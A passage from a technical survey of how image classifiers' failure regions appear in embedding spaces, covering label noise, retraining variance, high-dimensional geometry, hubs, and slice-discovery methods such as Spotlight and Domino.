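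Accuracy fell as distance grew, and it fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits than for one also trained on corrupted digits. The digits 3 and 9 were harder to classify than 0 and 7. Some of the decline resulted from measuring distance along directions the researchers had chosen for their effect on the classifier. When they used most or all of the directions, accuracy no longer fell steadily.

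Plotting accuracy against distance from a centre can also make sharp edges look gradual. Suppose the classifier fails abruptly 2 units out in one direction and 6 units out in another. The plot averages the two, and with a hundred directions the steps would blend into a smooth slope. When Le Coz and colleagues started from one image and changed one number at a time, the probability of the true class dropped steeply from about 1 to 0. Their study therefore shows both patterns in the margin model, abrupt changes for a single image and a gradual decline for a population.

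In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues trained a generator to produce images near the decision boundary of a given two-class classifier, rewarding images that left the classifier undecided. They generated 15,000 images for each task and kept only those that the classifier scored close to an even split, discarding 86% on average. They took embeddings of the remaining images from the classifier's last hidden layer, reduced their dimensions and clustered them, using the most central image of each cluster as its example.

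For a classifier that separates sevens from ones, all the examples lacked part of the seven's upper stroke, which is a plausible source of confusion. The clusters were only moderately distinct, scoring between 0.26 and 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The images that passed the filter were also much less realistic than those in the full set.

An image on the classifier's decision boundary is not necessarily misclassified. The generated images have no independent labels, and some may be neither a seven nor a one. The method maps where the classifier switches classes, but someone would still have to label the images to find out where it fails.

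### When the label is in doubt

A classifier makes an error when its answer differs from the label, so if the label is uncertain, it is also uncertain whether the classifier made an error. Suppose that 70 out of 100 competent annotators would call the hair blond in photographs at some position in an embedding space. If each photograph's label comes from one annotator, a classifier that always answers "blond" there has a local error rate of 0.3. As the hair gets darker, fewer annotators call it blond, and the error rate rises until the classifier's answer changes.

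Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a stretch in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*. They blended CLIP's embeddings of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions and generated 300 pictures from the blends. As the proportion of "a rabbit" increased, the share of people who answered "rabbit" rose along an S-shaped curve. Eight classifiers produced similar curves, mostly steeper and biased towards "rabbit". The researchers drew each classifier's answers at random according to its probabilities, so these curves are smoother than its actual decisions would be. Counting errors in the middle of the range requires first deciding what the pictures show.

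Ordinary test sets have many doubtful labels too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The original label often came from the search query used to find the image, and that query might not match the most prominent object.

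Some of the mistakes were obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier. Others took research to correct. The annotators fixed the label on a photograph of a snake that looks nearly identical to another species by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. Many disputes were about definitions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. At first the annotators tried to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so they limited themselves to what stands out at first sight. In an earlier trial on hard images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer about half the time.

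Two careful relabellings of the same images can disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with those of an earlier relabelling, and the two sets agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 15.7% by the earlier ones.

Wrong labels are common among apparent errors. According to the new labels, 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 network "misclassified" had a wrong label. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's conventionally trained classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Anyone who looks for a failure region by collecting the most persistent errors is therefore likely to collect many wrongly labelled images.

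Wrong labels can also hide errors. The ResNet-50 got about a quarter of all images wrong, so its "errors" on mislabelled images make up about 7% of the whole set. Since 11.1% of all labels are wrong, the network must have matched the wrong label on the remaining 4%, and the test counted those answers as correct.

Wrong labels scattered at random make the measured error rate change more gradually across the boundary without moving the boundary. With two classes and a share ε of wrong labels, a true local error rate r appears as ε + (1 − 2ε)r. At ε = 0.11, a true rate of 5% appears as 15% and a true rate of 80% appears as 73%. The slope is 22% lower everywhere, so the boundary looks wider than it is. With an error-rate cutoff of 0.1, the failure region would cover the entire space. If wrong labels cluster, as they might among similar snakes, they would create an apparent failure region where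 the classifier may be correct.

### Training the same network twice

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Two networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate overall but get different images wrong.

Under the margin model, training runs with different seeds would disagree mostly about images near the edge of a failure region. Suppose that retraining changes each image's margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An image with an average margin of 3 would fail in about one run out of 740. With an average margin of 1, it would fail in 16% of runs, and two runs would disagree about it 27% of the time. At an average margin of 0, they would disagree half the time.

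A local error rate is defined for one trained classifier, whose random seed is fixed. Retraining with a new seed moves the edge of a failure region but doesn't necessarily make it fuzzier in either version. However, averaging the error rates of several versions will give a smoother curve than any one of them has.

*Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* (Tumer and Ghosh, 1999) calculates how much error such shifts add. The best decision boundary between two classes lies where both are equally probable. Close to it, the difference between the two probabilities grows in proportion to distance, with slope s. Misplacing the boundary by a distance b adds an error equal to the area of a triangle with base b and height sb, which is sb²/2. If training shifts the boundary at random around the best position with variance σ², the average added error is sσ²/2.

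With s = 0.2 and σ = 1, that comes to 0.1. If images are spread evenly over a line 10 units long, each unit contains a tenth of them, so the shifts add errors on 1% of all images. Averaging the outputs of N networks divides this added error by N if the networks' mistakes are independent and not biased in the same direction.

Different networks make quite different errors. The ResNet-50 in Guo's study got about 12,500 images wrong, but all 66 networks failed together on only 1,892. At least one other network therefore gave the expected answer on about 85% of the ResNet-50's errors. The networks also differed in design and training method, so changing only the random seed would probably change fewer results.

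*Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) isolates the effect of retraining more cleanly by comparing ten training runs on the same images, either retinal scans or photographs of birds. It measures how prone the network is to forget each training image after learning it. The average correlation between two runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 would mean full agreement and 0 no relation. Some images are thus consistently easier to forget, but chance plays a large part. These figures describe forgetting during training, not how often the runs disagree on new images. An earlier version of the paper reported correlations near zero because it matched images by their place in a list and often compared different images.

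Changing the training images is another source of variation. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested ways to stop predictions from changing when a model is trained on a different sample of scientific data. Bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, reduced the changes in every comparison. Averaging networks that differed only in their seeds did not consistently reduce them, probably because those networks all share the quirks of one training sample, so their mistakes lack the independence that Tumer and Ghosh's formula requires.

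### What unlimited data would leave

Unlimited training data would, in theory, remove the differences between runs. Tumer and Ghosh note that any method that converges on the true class probabilities would then approach the best possible decision boundary. The remaining error, called the Bayes error, comes from images that could belong to more than one class. Where 70% of the labels are "blond", the best possible classifier is still wrong 30% of the time. If that share changes gradually across the embedding space, the error rate will too.

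Images would still differ in their margins, but this might no longer matter. If the classifier's answer changed exactly where the correct label does, no image would fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Such a failure region would disappear rather than gain a sharp edge.

Turnbull and Čevora (2023) argue in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* that some instability is unavoidable. Because images can change continuously while labels are discrete, every classifier must have boundaries where its label switches, and a tiny change can flip the label of any image close to one. This applies even to a perfect classifier, so it does not show that errors are unavoidable. They also argue that the share of images close to a boundary shrinks as resolution rises.

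How much unlimited data would help also depends on where the data come from. A network trained only on daytime photographs may learn little about night scenes, however many photographs it sees. If the network is too small or the training method is consistently biased, the boundary can stay in the wrong place no matter how much data is added. If the embedding leaves out the detail that causes the errors, images the network gets right and images it gets wrong will still share positions.

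More test images would not remove wrong labels either, because the new images would have the same share of them, but collecting more labels for each image can help. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, researchers gathered about 50 votes per image, and by Guo's count the most common vote contradicted the official label for only 0.8% of images. Extra votes correct careless mistakes, but when people disagree about what a picture shows, more votes only measure the disagreement more precisely.

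## How embeddings place correct and failing images close together

How sharp the edge of a failure region is depends partly on the embedding. A classifier's errors on a set of photographs can form a region with a sharp edge in the classifier's own last hidden layer, while the same errors form a region with a gradual edge in CLIP's embedding space. The number of dimensions also matters, because distances in 512 dimensions behave very differently from distances in two.

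### The plane in the last hidden layer

Let h be the list of numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer. If there are two classes, "blond" and "not blond", the output layer computes two scores, each a weighted sum plus a constant:

s₁ = w₁·h + b₁ and s₂ = w₂·h + b₂

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The classifier answers "blond" when s₁ is larger than s₂, which happens when

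w·h + b > 0, where w = w₁ − w₂ and b = b₁ − b₂

The decision boundary is the plane where w·h + b equals 0. For a blond person, w·h + b is also the margin, and dividing it by the length of w gives the distance to the plane. Among blond people, the local error rate therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at the plane, which is the sharp edge described earlier. With more than two classes, the boundary has several flat pieces, but the argument is the same.

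### How the mixing returns

The jump disappears, or shrinks, when both classes are counted together. Suppose the share of blond people at a signed distance u from the plane is 1/(1 + exp(−u)). At each position, the classifier mislabels the rarer class, so the error rate is 50% at the plane, 27% at a distance of 1, 12% at 2 and 5% at 3. With an error-rate cutoff of 20%, the failure region is a strip extending 1.39 to either side of the plane, and the error rate changes gradually across both edges.

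If training put the plane in the wrong place, at u = 1, the error rate would be 73% just on one side of it and 27% just on the other. So in a map of errors for both classes, the error rate can jump at the plane and change gradually farther away.

Clustering mixes correct and failing images even within one class. K-means produces roughly round groups, which can straddle the plane. If the members' distances from the plane follow a normal distribution, and the group's centre lies 0.42 standard deviations on the wrong side, the classifier gets 34% of the group right. This is about the accuracy Yu and colleagues reported for their blond slice, so a perfectly sharp boundary could produce a slice as mixed as theirs.

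K-means is unlikely to separate images along the plane, because only one of the 512 directions determines whether an image is on the right side. If images vary equally in every direction, that one contributes 0.2% of the squared distance between them. Training probably stretches the layer along it, but even if images varied five times as much in that direction as in any other, it would contribute less than 5%.

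Some methods reduce the layer to two dimensions before grouping images. Konforti and colleagues note that GEORGE does this, and so does PlaneSpot, which Wang and colleagues compare with their own method. The reduction puts images that were far apart close together, including images from opposite sides of the decision boundary. For a linear projection of a normally distributed cloud, the effect depends on the angle θ between w and the two dimensions kept. At 0 degrees, the edge stays sharp. At larger angles, the error rate for one class rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over a distance of 1.1 × tan θ standard deviations, which is 0.6 at 30 degrees and 1.9 at 60 degrees.

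GEORGE and PlaneSpot use nonlinear projections, so these figures only illustrate the principle. PlaneSpot also gives its grouping step the classifier's confidence, which should restore some of the information the projection loses.

### Images that coincide in CLIP

In a separate embedding such as CLIP, no plane has to divide right from wrong. The classifier's margin is not a function of an image's position there, so images at one position can have different margins. If their margins follow a normal distribution with mean m(z) and standard deviation τ, the local error rate within one class is

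r(z) = Φ(−m(z)/τ)

When τ is close to 0, the edge is almost as sharp as in the classifier's own layer. With a mean margin of 1, the error rate is 2% if τ is 0.5 and 31% if τ is 2. An auditor could get a rough upper estimate of τ by fitting a formula that predicts the margin from the CLIP embedding and measuring its prediction error on new images.

τ can be large because CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image to 512. To a first approximation, there are therefore 150,016 independent ways to change the image without affecting its embedding. Most of these changes would look like faint noise, so this count does not show that visibly different photographs have the same embedding.

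Training determines which visible differences an embedding loses. CLIP learns from captions, so nothing requires it to place two photographs far apart if the same captions would fit both. Captions rarely mention details such as the light on someone's hair or the angle of their head.

*PRIME* tested how well distance in CLIP tracks visible traits, using pairs of CelebA photographs and the data set's 40 labels. The last column of this table gives the probability that a pair sharing at least the number of labels in that row is farther apart than a random pair.

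| Labels shared, at least | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.49 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 3 | 9.23 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 5 | 8.89 | 1.21 | 34% |
| 7 | 8.32 | 1.80 | 25% |

Sharing five labels brings two faces only 6% closer on average. *PRIME* concludes that if a classifier fails on people who share certain labels, a group of images found by distance will inevitably include irrelevant ones. The failure region would therefore have a fuzzy boundary in CLIP even if the classifier failed on exactly those people.

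The conclusion is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Two faces that share five labels can differ in the other 35, and Wu and colleagues' repeat labelling showed that some of those labels are unreliable. The figures also cover pairs from the whole collection, whereas mixing at an edge depends on an image's closest neighbours. The standard deviation nearly doubles in the bottom row, so some pairs with many shared labels must be much closer than the mean.

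*PRIME* examined close neighbours in a second test, which counted the labels shared by most of the images nearest to a random photograph. The test then searched the whole collection for the largest set of labels that the photograph shared with the same number of images, and that set was much larger. However, the second count is the best result from a search over all possible groups, so it would probably be higher even with a good embedding.

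### A sharp edge or a recognisable group

A plane in the last hidden layer separates errors exactly, but it puts every error of one kind on the same side, whatever caused it. CLIP embeddings group similar-looking images more closely, but they mix images the classifier gets right with images it gets wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared the two kinds of embedding using the same grouping method. Recovery of planted slices was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the classifier's own layer than with CLIP, though the gap was much smaller for "correlation" slices.

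The experiment had three kinds of slice. In a rare slice, a subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class in training. In a noisy-label slice, up to 30% of a subclass had wrong labels. In a correlation slice, the class tended to appear together with another feature, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains, so the classifier could learn to detect that feature instead. Its hidden layer would then have to contain some information about the feature, which would explain why the layer does relatively well on correlation slices. Training doesn't require the layer to represent a rare subclass separately. On chest X-rays, too, the classifier's layer was the worst embedding for rare and noisy-label slices but competitive for correlation slices.

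Another result from the same study fits this explanation. On correlation slices of natural images, one of the simplest methods tested, which sorts images by true class and predicted class without measuring how similar they look, beat Domino. When one false association causes most of the errors, separating correct from incorrect predictions already nearly isolates a recognisable group.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random, so there was no other slice to find. On average, 57% of the ten highest-ranked images belonged to the planted slice with CLIP, compared with about 48% with BiT, a network trained without text, and 34% with an untrained network. With real classifiers, the two trained networks tied. An untrained network can respond only to things like colour and layout, so a fair part of the score must come from simple visual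 similarity. The ten highest-ranked images usually come from the middle of a group, so all these scores are weak evidence about its edge.

### Grouping errors by their cause

Wang and colleagues define a coherent slice as one where the classifier is wrong for the same reason, and they look for the reason in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image were removed and the network retrained. Each test image therefore has a list of influences, one for each training image. InfEmbed compresses this list to about 100 numbers, called an influence embedding, and clusters the embeddings with k-means.

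If only the output layer is considered, and a final rescaling is left out, the similarity of two images in this space is

(y − p)·(y′ − p′) × (h·h′)

Here y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and h is the last hidden layer. Marked symbols refer to the second image. The first factor depends on how wrong the classifier was, and the second is ordinary similarity in the hidden layer.

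For two classes, let g and g′ be 1 minus the probability given to the true class for each of two images. The first factor is then 2gg′ if the images have the same true class and −2gg′ if they do not. For images with the same true class, the factor is 1.62 for two confident errors with g = 0.9, but 0.09 for one such error and a confident correct answer with g = 0.05. The embedding therefore places confident correct answers near the centre of the space and confident errors far from it.

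Influence embeddings also undo the mixing caused by counting both classes together. If images of a blond person and a dark-haired person share a position in the hidden layer, and the classifier gives both a 0.9 probability of "blond", their values of g are 0.1 and 0.9. The first factor is −0.18, so their embeddings point in opposite directions. But the edge becomes sharper mainly for confident answers, because a photograph that the classifier gets barely right, with g = 0.49, stays next to a similar one that it gets barely wrong, with g = 0.51.

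The method found rare slices of natural images much better than Domino, with 65% of its top ten images correct against 40% for Domino. The gain was smaller for correlation slices (55% against 45%) and noisy labels (67% against 60%). In a separate test with artificial images, the method found 91% of the planted weaknesses, against 85% for PlaneSpot, but had a higher false discovery rate (15% against 7%).

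Errors with the same cause can occur on images that look different. On ImageNet, InfEmbed grouped errors on vine snakes with errors on analogue clocks. The training images that contributed most to these errors all contained a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. CLIP would probably place snakes and clocks far apart, which would split this error region in two in its embedding space.

Because the formula includes the true class y, an auditor can compute an influence embedding only for an image whose class is known. The auditor can therefore use the method to explain past errors, but not to check whether a new photograph lies inside a failure region. The method also finds only the kinds of error that occur in the test images.

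CB-SLICE, a method by Konforti and colleagues, explains failures using concepts that the classifier itself predicts. It needs a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE changes each predicted concept to see how much the class prediction changes, keeps the most influential concepts, and groups the misclassified images by their scores on those concepts. It then names each group after the concepts that most affect membership in it.

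As with a last hidden layer, images with identical full lists of predicted concepts get the same predicted class, so within one true class the edge of the failure region is sharp. Unlike the numbers in an ordinary hidden layer, the concepts have names. Dropping some of them would mix correct and failing images again, but this mixing would not appear in CB-SLICE's groups, which contain only errors.

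In a test on bird photographs, the well-known weakness was land birds photographed over water, but the classifier got about 80% of those right. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the classifier got wrong after incorrectly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized were waterbirds, and nearly all of those with a lake in the background were. "Land birds over water" therefore describes a region where the classifier gets most images right, and adding the predicted size narrows it to some of the failures.

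On that data set, 70% to 76% of the images in CB-SLICE's groups belonged to the matching known group, compared with 17% to 24% for Domino on the same models. But CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It sorted only errors, which Konforti and colleagues consider a likely reason for its better result, and its list of concepts included the backgrounds that define the known groups. An auditor who did not suspect the backgrounds might have left them off the list.

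### A small region close to everything

With hundreds of dimensions, even a small failure region can be close to almost every position in the space. If points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 512 dimensions, and any direction is called north, a point's height along that direction has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator. The northernmost 1% of the surface forms a cap that starts at a height of 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.10, so half of all points are within about 0.10 radians of the cap.

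According to *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018), the median straight-line distance between two random points is exactly √2 times the radius. That corresponds to a right angle, or 1.57 radians, so a typical point is about 15 times closer to the cap than to another random point.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that no other shape of region avoids this. Let a classifier get a share μ of a sphere in n dimensions wrong, where μ is at most one half. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

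Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere, but nothing about the classifier. The proof relies on the isoperimetric inequality, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies to the same problem. If every region of a given size is widened by the same distance, a cap grows the least. A cap therefore leaves the most points far away, and errors scattered in any other way are closer still.

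Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and one with radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. They then moved random points along the sphere in whatever direction raised the loss, and found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points. By the formula, the average distance to a region holding one ten-millionth of the sphere is at most about 0.23. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

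A two-dimensional plot of such a space can make errors look far more common than they are. Gilmer and colleagues plotted a slice along two directions chosen for causing errors. The network misclassified the entire outer circle in that slice, although its overall error rate was below one in ten million.

Real embeddings are not spread evenly over a sphere. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, doubts that this geometry by itself explains why real classifiers have errors close to ordinary images, since images may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions. The distances in *PRIME* allow a rough check. Their standard deviation is about 10% of their mean, compared with about 2% for random points on a sphere in 512 dimensions. That spread would fit a sphere in about 23 dimensions, where a 1% cap starts about 0.49 radians from a median point, instead of 0.10 in 512 dimensions.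 The estimate is crude (a normally distributed cloud would give about 47 dimensions) and covers only faces, but it suggests that the 0.10 figure makes failure regions in CLIP seem closer than they are.

### Cutting errors off with a plane

The same geometry has a more hopeful consequence. In many dimensions, a single plane can often cut one error off from thousands of correct answers. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*, state a theorem of this kind, known as a stochastic separation theorem. It assumes that the images are independent draws from one distribution and that the n numbers describing each image are independent of one another, lie between −1 and 1, and average 0. Let R² be the sum of their variances, e the position of the error and ε a number between 0 and 1. The plane consists of the positions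 x where

x·e = (1 − ε)R²

The probability that the error lies on or beyond this plane, while M other images all lie on the near side, is at least

1 − exp(−2R⁴ε²/n) − M exp(−R⁴(1 − ε)²/(2n))

With 512 numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, 9,999 other images and ε = 0.2, this comes to 98.9%. The theorem works because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so x·e is close to 0 for almost every other image, while e·e is close to R².

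This argument doesn't depend on e being an error. A plane could also isolate almost any correctly classified image. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) gives an example with 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball. With a probability above 99%, every point has a plane separating it from all the others. Being able to separate an error is therefore no evidence that it belongs to a failure region.

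Separating many errors at once is harder unless they have something in common. If k errors lie on a unit sphere at right angles to one another, the farthest plane from the centre that passes through all of them is at distance 1/√k. For 25 errors the distance is 0.2, and in 512 dimensions only about three random points in a million lie beyond the plane. For 100 errors the distance is 0.1, and 1.2% of random points lie beyond the plane, or about 120 of 10,000 correct answers. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, likewise find that their guarantee weakens as the number of unrelated errors grows. The guarantee need not weaken if the errors point in similar directions.

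Gorban and colleagues describe two experiments that fit this pattern. In the first, they took 25 random false alarms from a network that detects pedestrians and tried to remove them with one plane in the network's second-to-last layer. When they reduced the layer to more than 87 dimensions, the plane removed all 25 without affecting any correct detection in the training set, but with 50 or fewer the separation was imperfect. In the second, on street video, one plane removed more than ten false alarms without losing any correct detections, but removing further false alarms gradually began to remove real pedestrians as well.

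The second experiment used an older face detector on street video from Montreal, with a stronger detector providing the correct answers. The older detector produced 21,896 true detections and 9,372 false ones, each described in 200 dimensions. One plane filtered out 90% of the errors and lost 5% of the true faces. At those rates, filtering the whole set would remove about 8,400 false detections and 1,100 real faces.

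At most 200 directions can be perpendicular to one another in 200 dimensions, so the theorem for unrelated errors cannot explain this result. The false detections must have had something in common, perhaps only that they did not look like faces. Still, a tenth of the errors fell on the same side as most of the true faces, and a twentieth of the true faces fell on the side with most of the errors. Adding planes for smaller clusters of errors improved the results, which would make sense if the errors had several causes.

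The separation theorems also depend on how the data are distributed. Gorban and colleagues warn that small clusters can violate the theorems' assumptions, and Gorban and Tyukin stress that the number of coordinates is not the real dimension of the data. In one of their examples, 62 measurements with about 520,000 coordinates each had a real dimension of only four or five.

### Why neither theorem determines an image's neighbours

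A failure region can be close to nearly every point and still be easy to separate with a plane. The cap is an example, since it is exactly the part of the sphere beyond a plane that passes 0.10 from the centre. About half of all points lie within 0.10 of that plane, and 99% lie within 0.21, but each point is still on the correct side of it.

Gilmer and colleagues' theorem is about the distance to the nearest position where the classifier would fail, whether or not any test image is there. The separation theorems are instead about a finite set of sampled images, which are far apart. In Gilmer and colleagues' 500-dimensional case, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, but the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. An image's nearest neighbours in a test set could therefore all be classified correctly even though a failure region starts very close to the image.

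A calculation shows how little the neighbours might reveal. Place 10,000 images evenly on the sphere in 512 dimensions and let the classifier fail on the whole 1% cap and nowhere else. The edge is perfectly sharp. An image's nearest neighbour is typically about 1.29 away, and the images at that distance are spread over much of the sphere:

| Position of the image | True local error rate | Share of errors at the nearest neighbour's distance |
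|---|---|---|
| On the equator | 0% | 0.9% |
| Just outside the cap | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average height of images inside the cap | 100% | 2.9% |

The failure rate among an image's neighbours would rise slightly and gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%. Images inside the cap lie close to its edge, on average only 0.015 above it, so few images have mostly failing neighbours.

Fewer effective dimensions make neighbours more informative. On a sphere in 23 dimensions, the share of errors near an image at the edge would be about 15% instead of 2.5%. Real images also form clusters, and a search for a photograph's neighbours in CLIP usually returns similar pictures, as in Herzog and Wang's test with cats and dogs. Gorban and Tyukin's observation that similarity search can become useless in high dimensions applies to points without such structure. Neither theorem determines how correct and failing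 images mix around a particular photograph, so this has to be measured.

### Hubs

Some images, called hubs, are near neighbours of very many others. If each image in a collection has a list of its ten nearest neighbours, an image appears on ten lists on average, but the number can vary widely from image to image.

In few dimensions, geometry limits how many points can have the same nearest neighbour. A point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others on a line and at most six in a plane, even counting ties. In 24 dimensions the limit is 196,560, which is too high to matter in practice for an ordinary test set.

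Hubs tend to form near the centre of a cloud of points. The average squared distance from a point to the rest of the cloud is its own squared distance from the centre plus a constant, so central points are closer to the others on average. This makes little difference in two dimensions, where a point's neighbours depend on its immediate surroundings. In many dimensions, all distances are so similar that being slightly closer on average can make a central point a near neighbour of many others.

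If 10,000 points are drawn from a normal distribution in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, their squared distances from the centre average 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A point at the average distance is among the ten nearest neighbours of about 0.8 other points. A point with a squared distance of 448, two standard deviations below the average, is among the ten nearest neighbours of about 57.

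If the classifier gets that central image wrong, the error rate among neighbours rises by ten percentage points for each of those 57 images. An error on the more typical image usually changes none of these rates. A few central images can therefore make it look as if there is a wide, gradual failure region, or hide a real one if the classifier gets them right.

Subtracting the average embedding and then scaling every embedding to the same length would remove the problem in this example, because the points would then be spread evenly over a sphere, which has no central points. Scaling alone is not always enough, because if the embeddings share a common direction, the images closest to it have the highest average cosine similarity to all the others and can still become hubs.

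## Methods that give images graded membership in a failure region

Membership weights measure different things in different methods, but they are not local error rates. A weight of 0.7 could mean that an image lies close to the centre of a failure region, or that it probably belongs to a certain group. Five methods that search embeddings for failures use graded scores, and a sixth uses yes-or-no rules.

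### Spotlight: closeness to a centre

Spotlight looks for a ball in the classifier's last hidden layer where the average loss is high. The ball has a centre μ and a number τ that sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The image at position x gets the weight

k = max(1 − τ(x − μ)², 0)

where (x − μ)² is the squared distance to the centre. The weight is 1 at the centre and reaches 0 at a distance of 1/√τ. Some later papers call this kernel Gaussian, but a Gaussian never reaches 0, so the published formula gives the ball a definite outer edge.

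The search chooses μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and S is the minimum size, measured in total weight.

In the earlier example of ten images on a line, each error counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0. With the centre at 7 and τ = 1/9, the weight reaches 0 at a distance of 3.

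| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Weight | 0 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0 |

The total weight is 3.89, of which 2.78 falls on errors, so the weighted error is 0.714. A hard interval from 5 to 9 contains the same five images and has an error rate of 0.6. The weighted figure is higher only because the two correct images happen to lie near the rim, where they count for less. (This is not the best position, either. Moving the centre to 6.5 raises the weighted error to 0.740.)

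The weights reflect only how far an image is from the centre, not how likely the classifier is to get it wrong. The correct images at 5 and 9 get 0.56, while the errors at 4 and 10 get 0.

Without the minimum size S, the search would shrink the ball until it held a single bad error. The longest run of errors on the line has three images, so any S above 3 forces the ball to include an image the model got right. The edge of Spotlight's ball therefore depends heavily on S, which the user chooses before the search, as well as on where the errors stop.

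d'Eon and colleagues replace the hard minimum with a penalty that starts when the total weight drops below S plus a buffer and grows as it approaches S. They begin with a huge, faint ball that covers the whole data set, then adjust its centre and width over 5,000 small steps while narrowing the buffer. Starting wide makes it less likely that the ball settles on the first few errors it meets.

They tried minimum sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the images. The small spotlights were too selective for them to see a common theme, and the largest were too inclusive. They settled on 2% for images, because a person can look through the pictures, and 5% for text and film ratings, where they needed summary statistics.

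The 2% minimum limits which failures the method can find. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so each spotlight needs a total weight of at least 1,000. Each class has only 50 images, and no image can weigh more than 1, so every spotlight must draw on at least 20 classes, and a failure confined to one class cannot fill a spotlight. The spotlights found on ImageNet covered broad themes, such as tools, or green plants that often hid an animal.

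A spotlight can also include many more images than its nominal size. If images fill a ball evenly in m dimensions, their average weight is 2/(m + 2), because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface, where weights are low. In ten dimensions the average is one sixth, so a total weight equal to 2% of the images would be spread over 12% of them. Real images are not spread evenly, but counting every image with a weight above 0 as part of the failure region may make the region much larger than intended.

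A high average loss doesn't guarantee a high error rate. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.001 on one image and 0.95 on nine others. The average loss is 0.74 and the error rate is 10%. If it instead gives the true class a probability of 0.49 on all ten images, every answer is wrong, but the average loss is only 0.71, so Spotlight would score the first group higher.

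To find a second region, the method discounts each loss according to the image's weight in the first one:

ℓ′ = (1 − k / largest k) × ℓ

On the ten images, the error at 7 drops to a loss of 0, those at 6 and 8 drop to 0.11, and those at 4 and 10 keep their full loss of 1. An error that has only partial weight in the first spotlight can therefore also contribute to a second. The discounted images stay in the data, where their reduced losses make them look like images the model got right. They lower the average loss of any later spotlight that overlaps the first, so if a failure region is much wider than one spotlight, later spotlights will tend to land around its edge.

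### Domino: probability of belonging to a group

Domino divides the whole embedding into overlapping groups, or slices. It assumes that each image comes from one slice, chosen at random. In this model, the positions of a slice's images follow a normal distribution around its centre, and each slice has its own proportions of true and predicted labels.

Fitting the model means finding the slices that make the observed data most probable. With zᵢ for the position, yᵢ for the true label and ŷᵢ for the prediction, the quantity to maximise is

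Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) P(zᵢ | j) P(yᵢ | j)^γ P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first computes each image's membership in slice j from the current slices, by dividing that slice's term in the inner sum by the total over all slices. It then uses the memberships to recompute each slice's centre, spread and label proportions, counting an image with a membership of 0.3 as three tenths of an image.

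The exponent γ controls how much labels and predictions matter compared with position. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which has the same effect as observing each label and prediction ten times. They recommend lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does too well on them.

Consider images of blond people that lie equally close to two slices of equal size. The classifier gets 60% of the first slice wrong and 10% of the second. These are the memberships in the first slice:

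| Image | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 0.31 | 0.0003 |
| Misclassified | 0.86 | more than 0.9999 |

When γ is 10, two images at the same position get nearly opposite weights. The weight then mostly reflects whether the classifier was right, which the auditor already knew.

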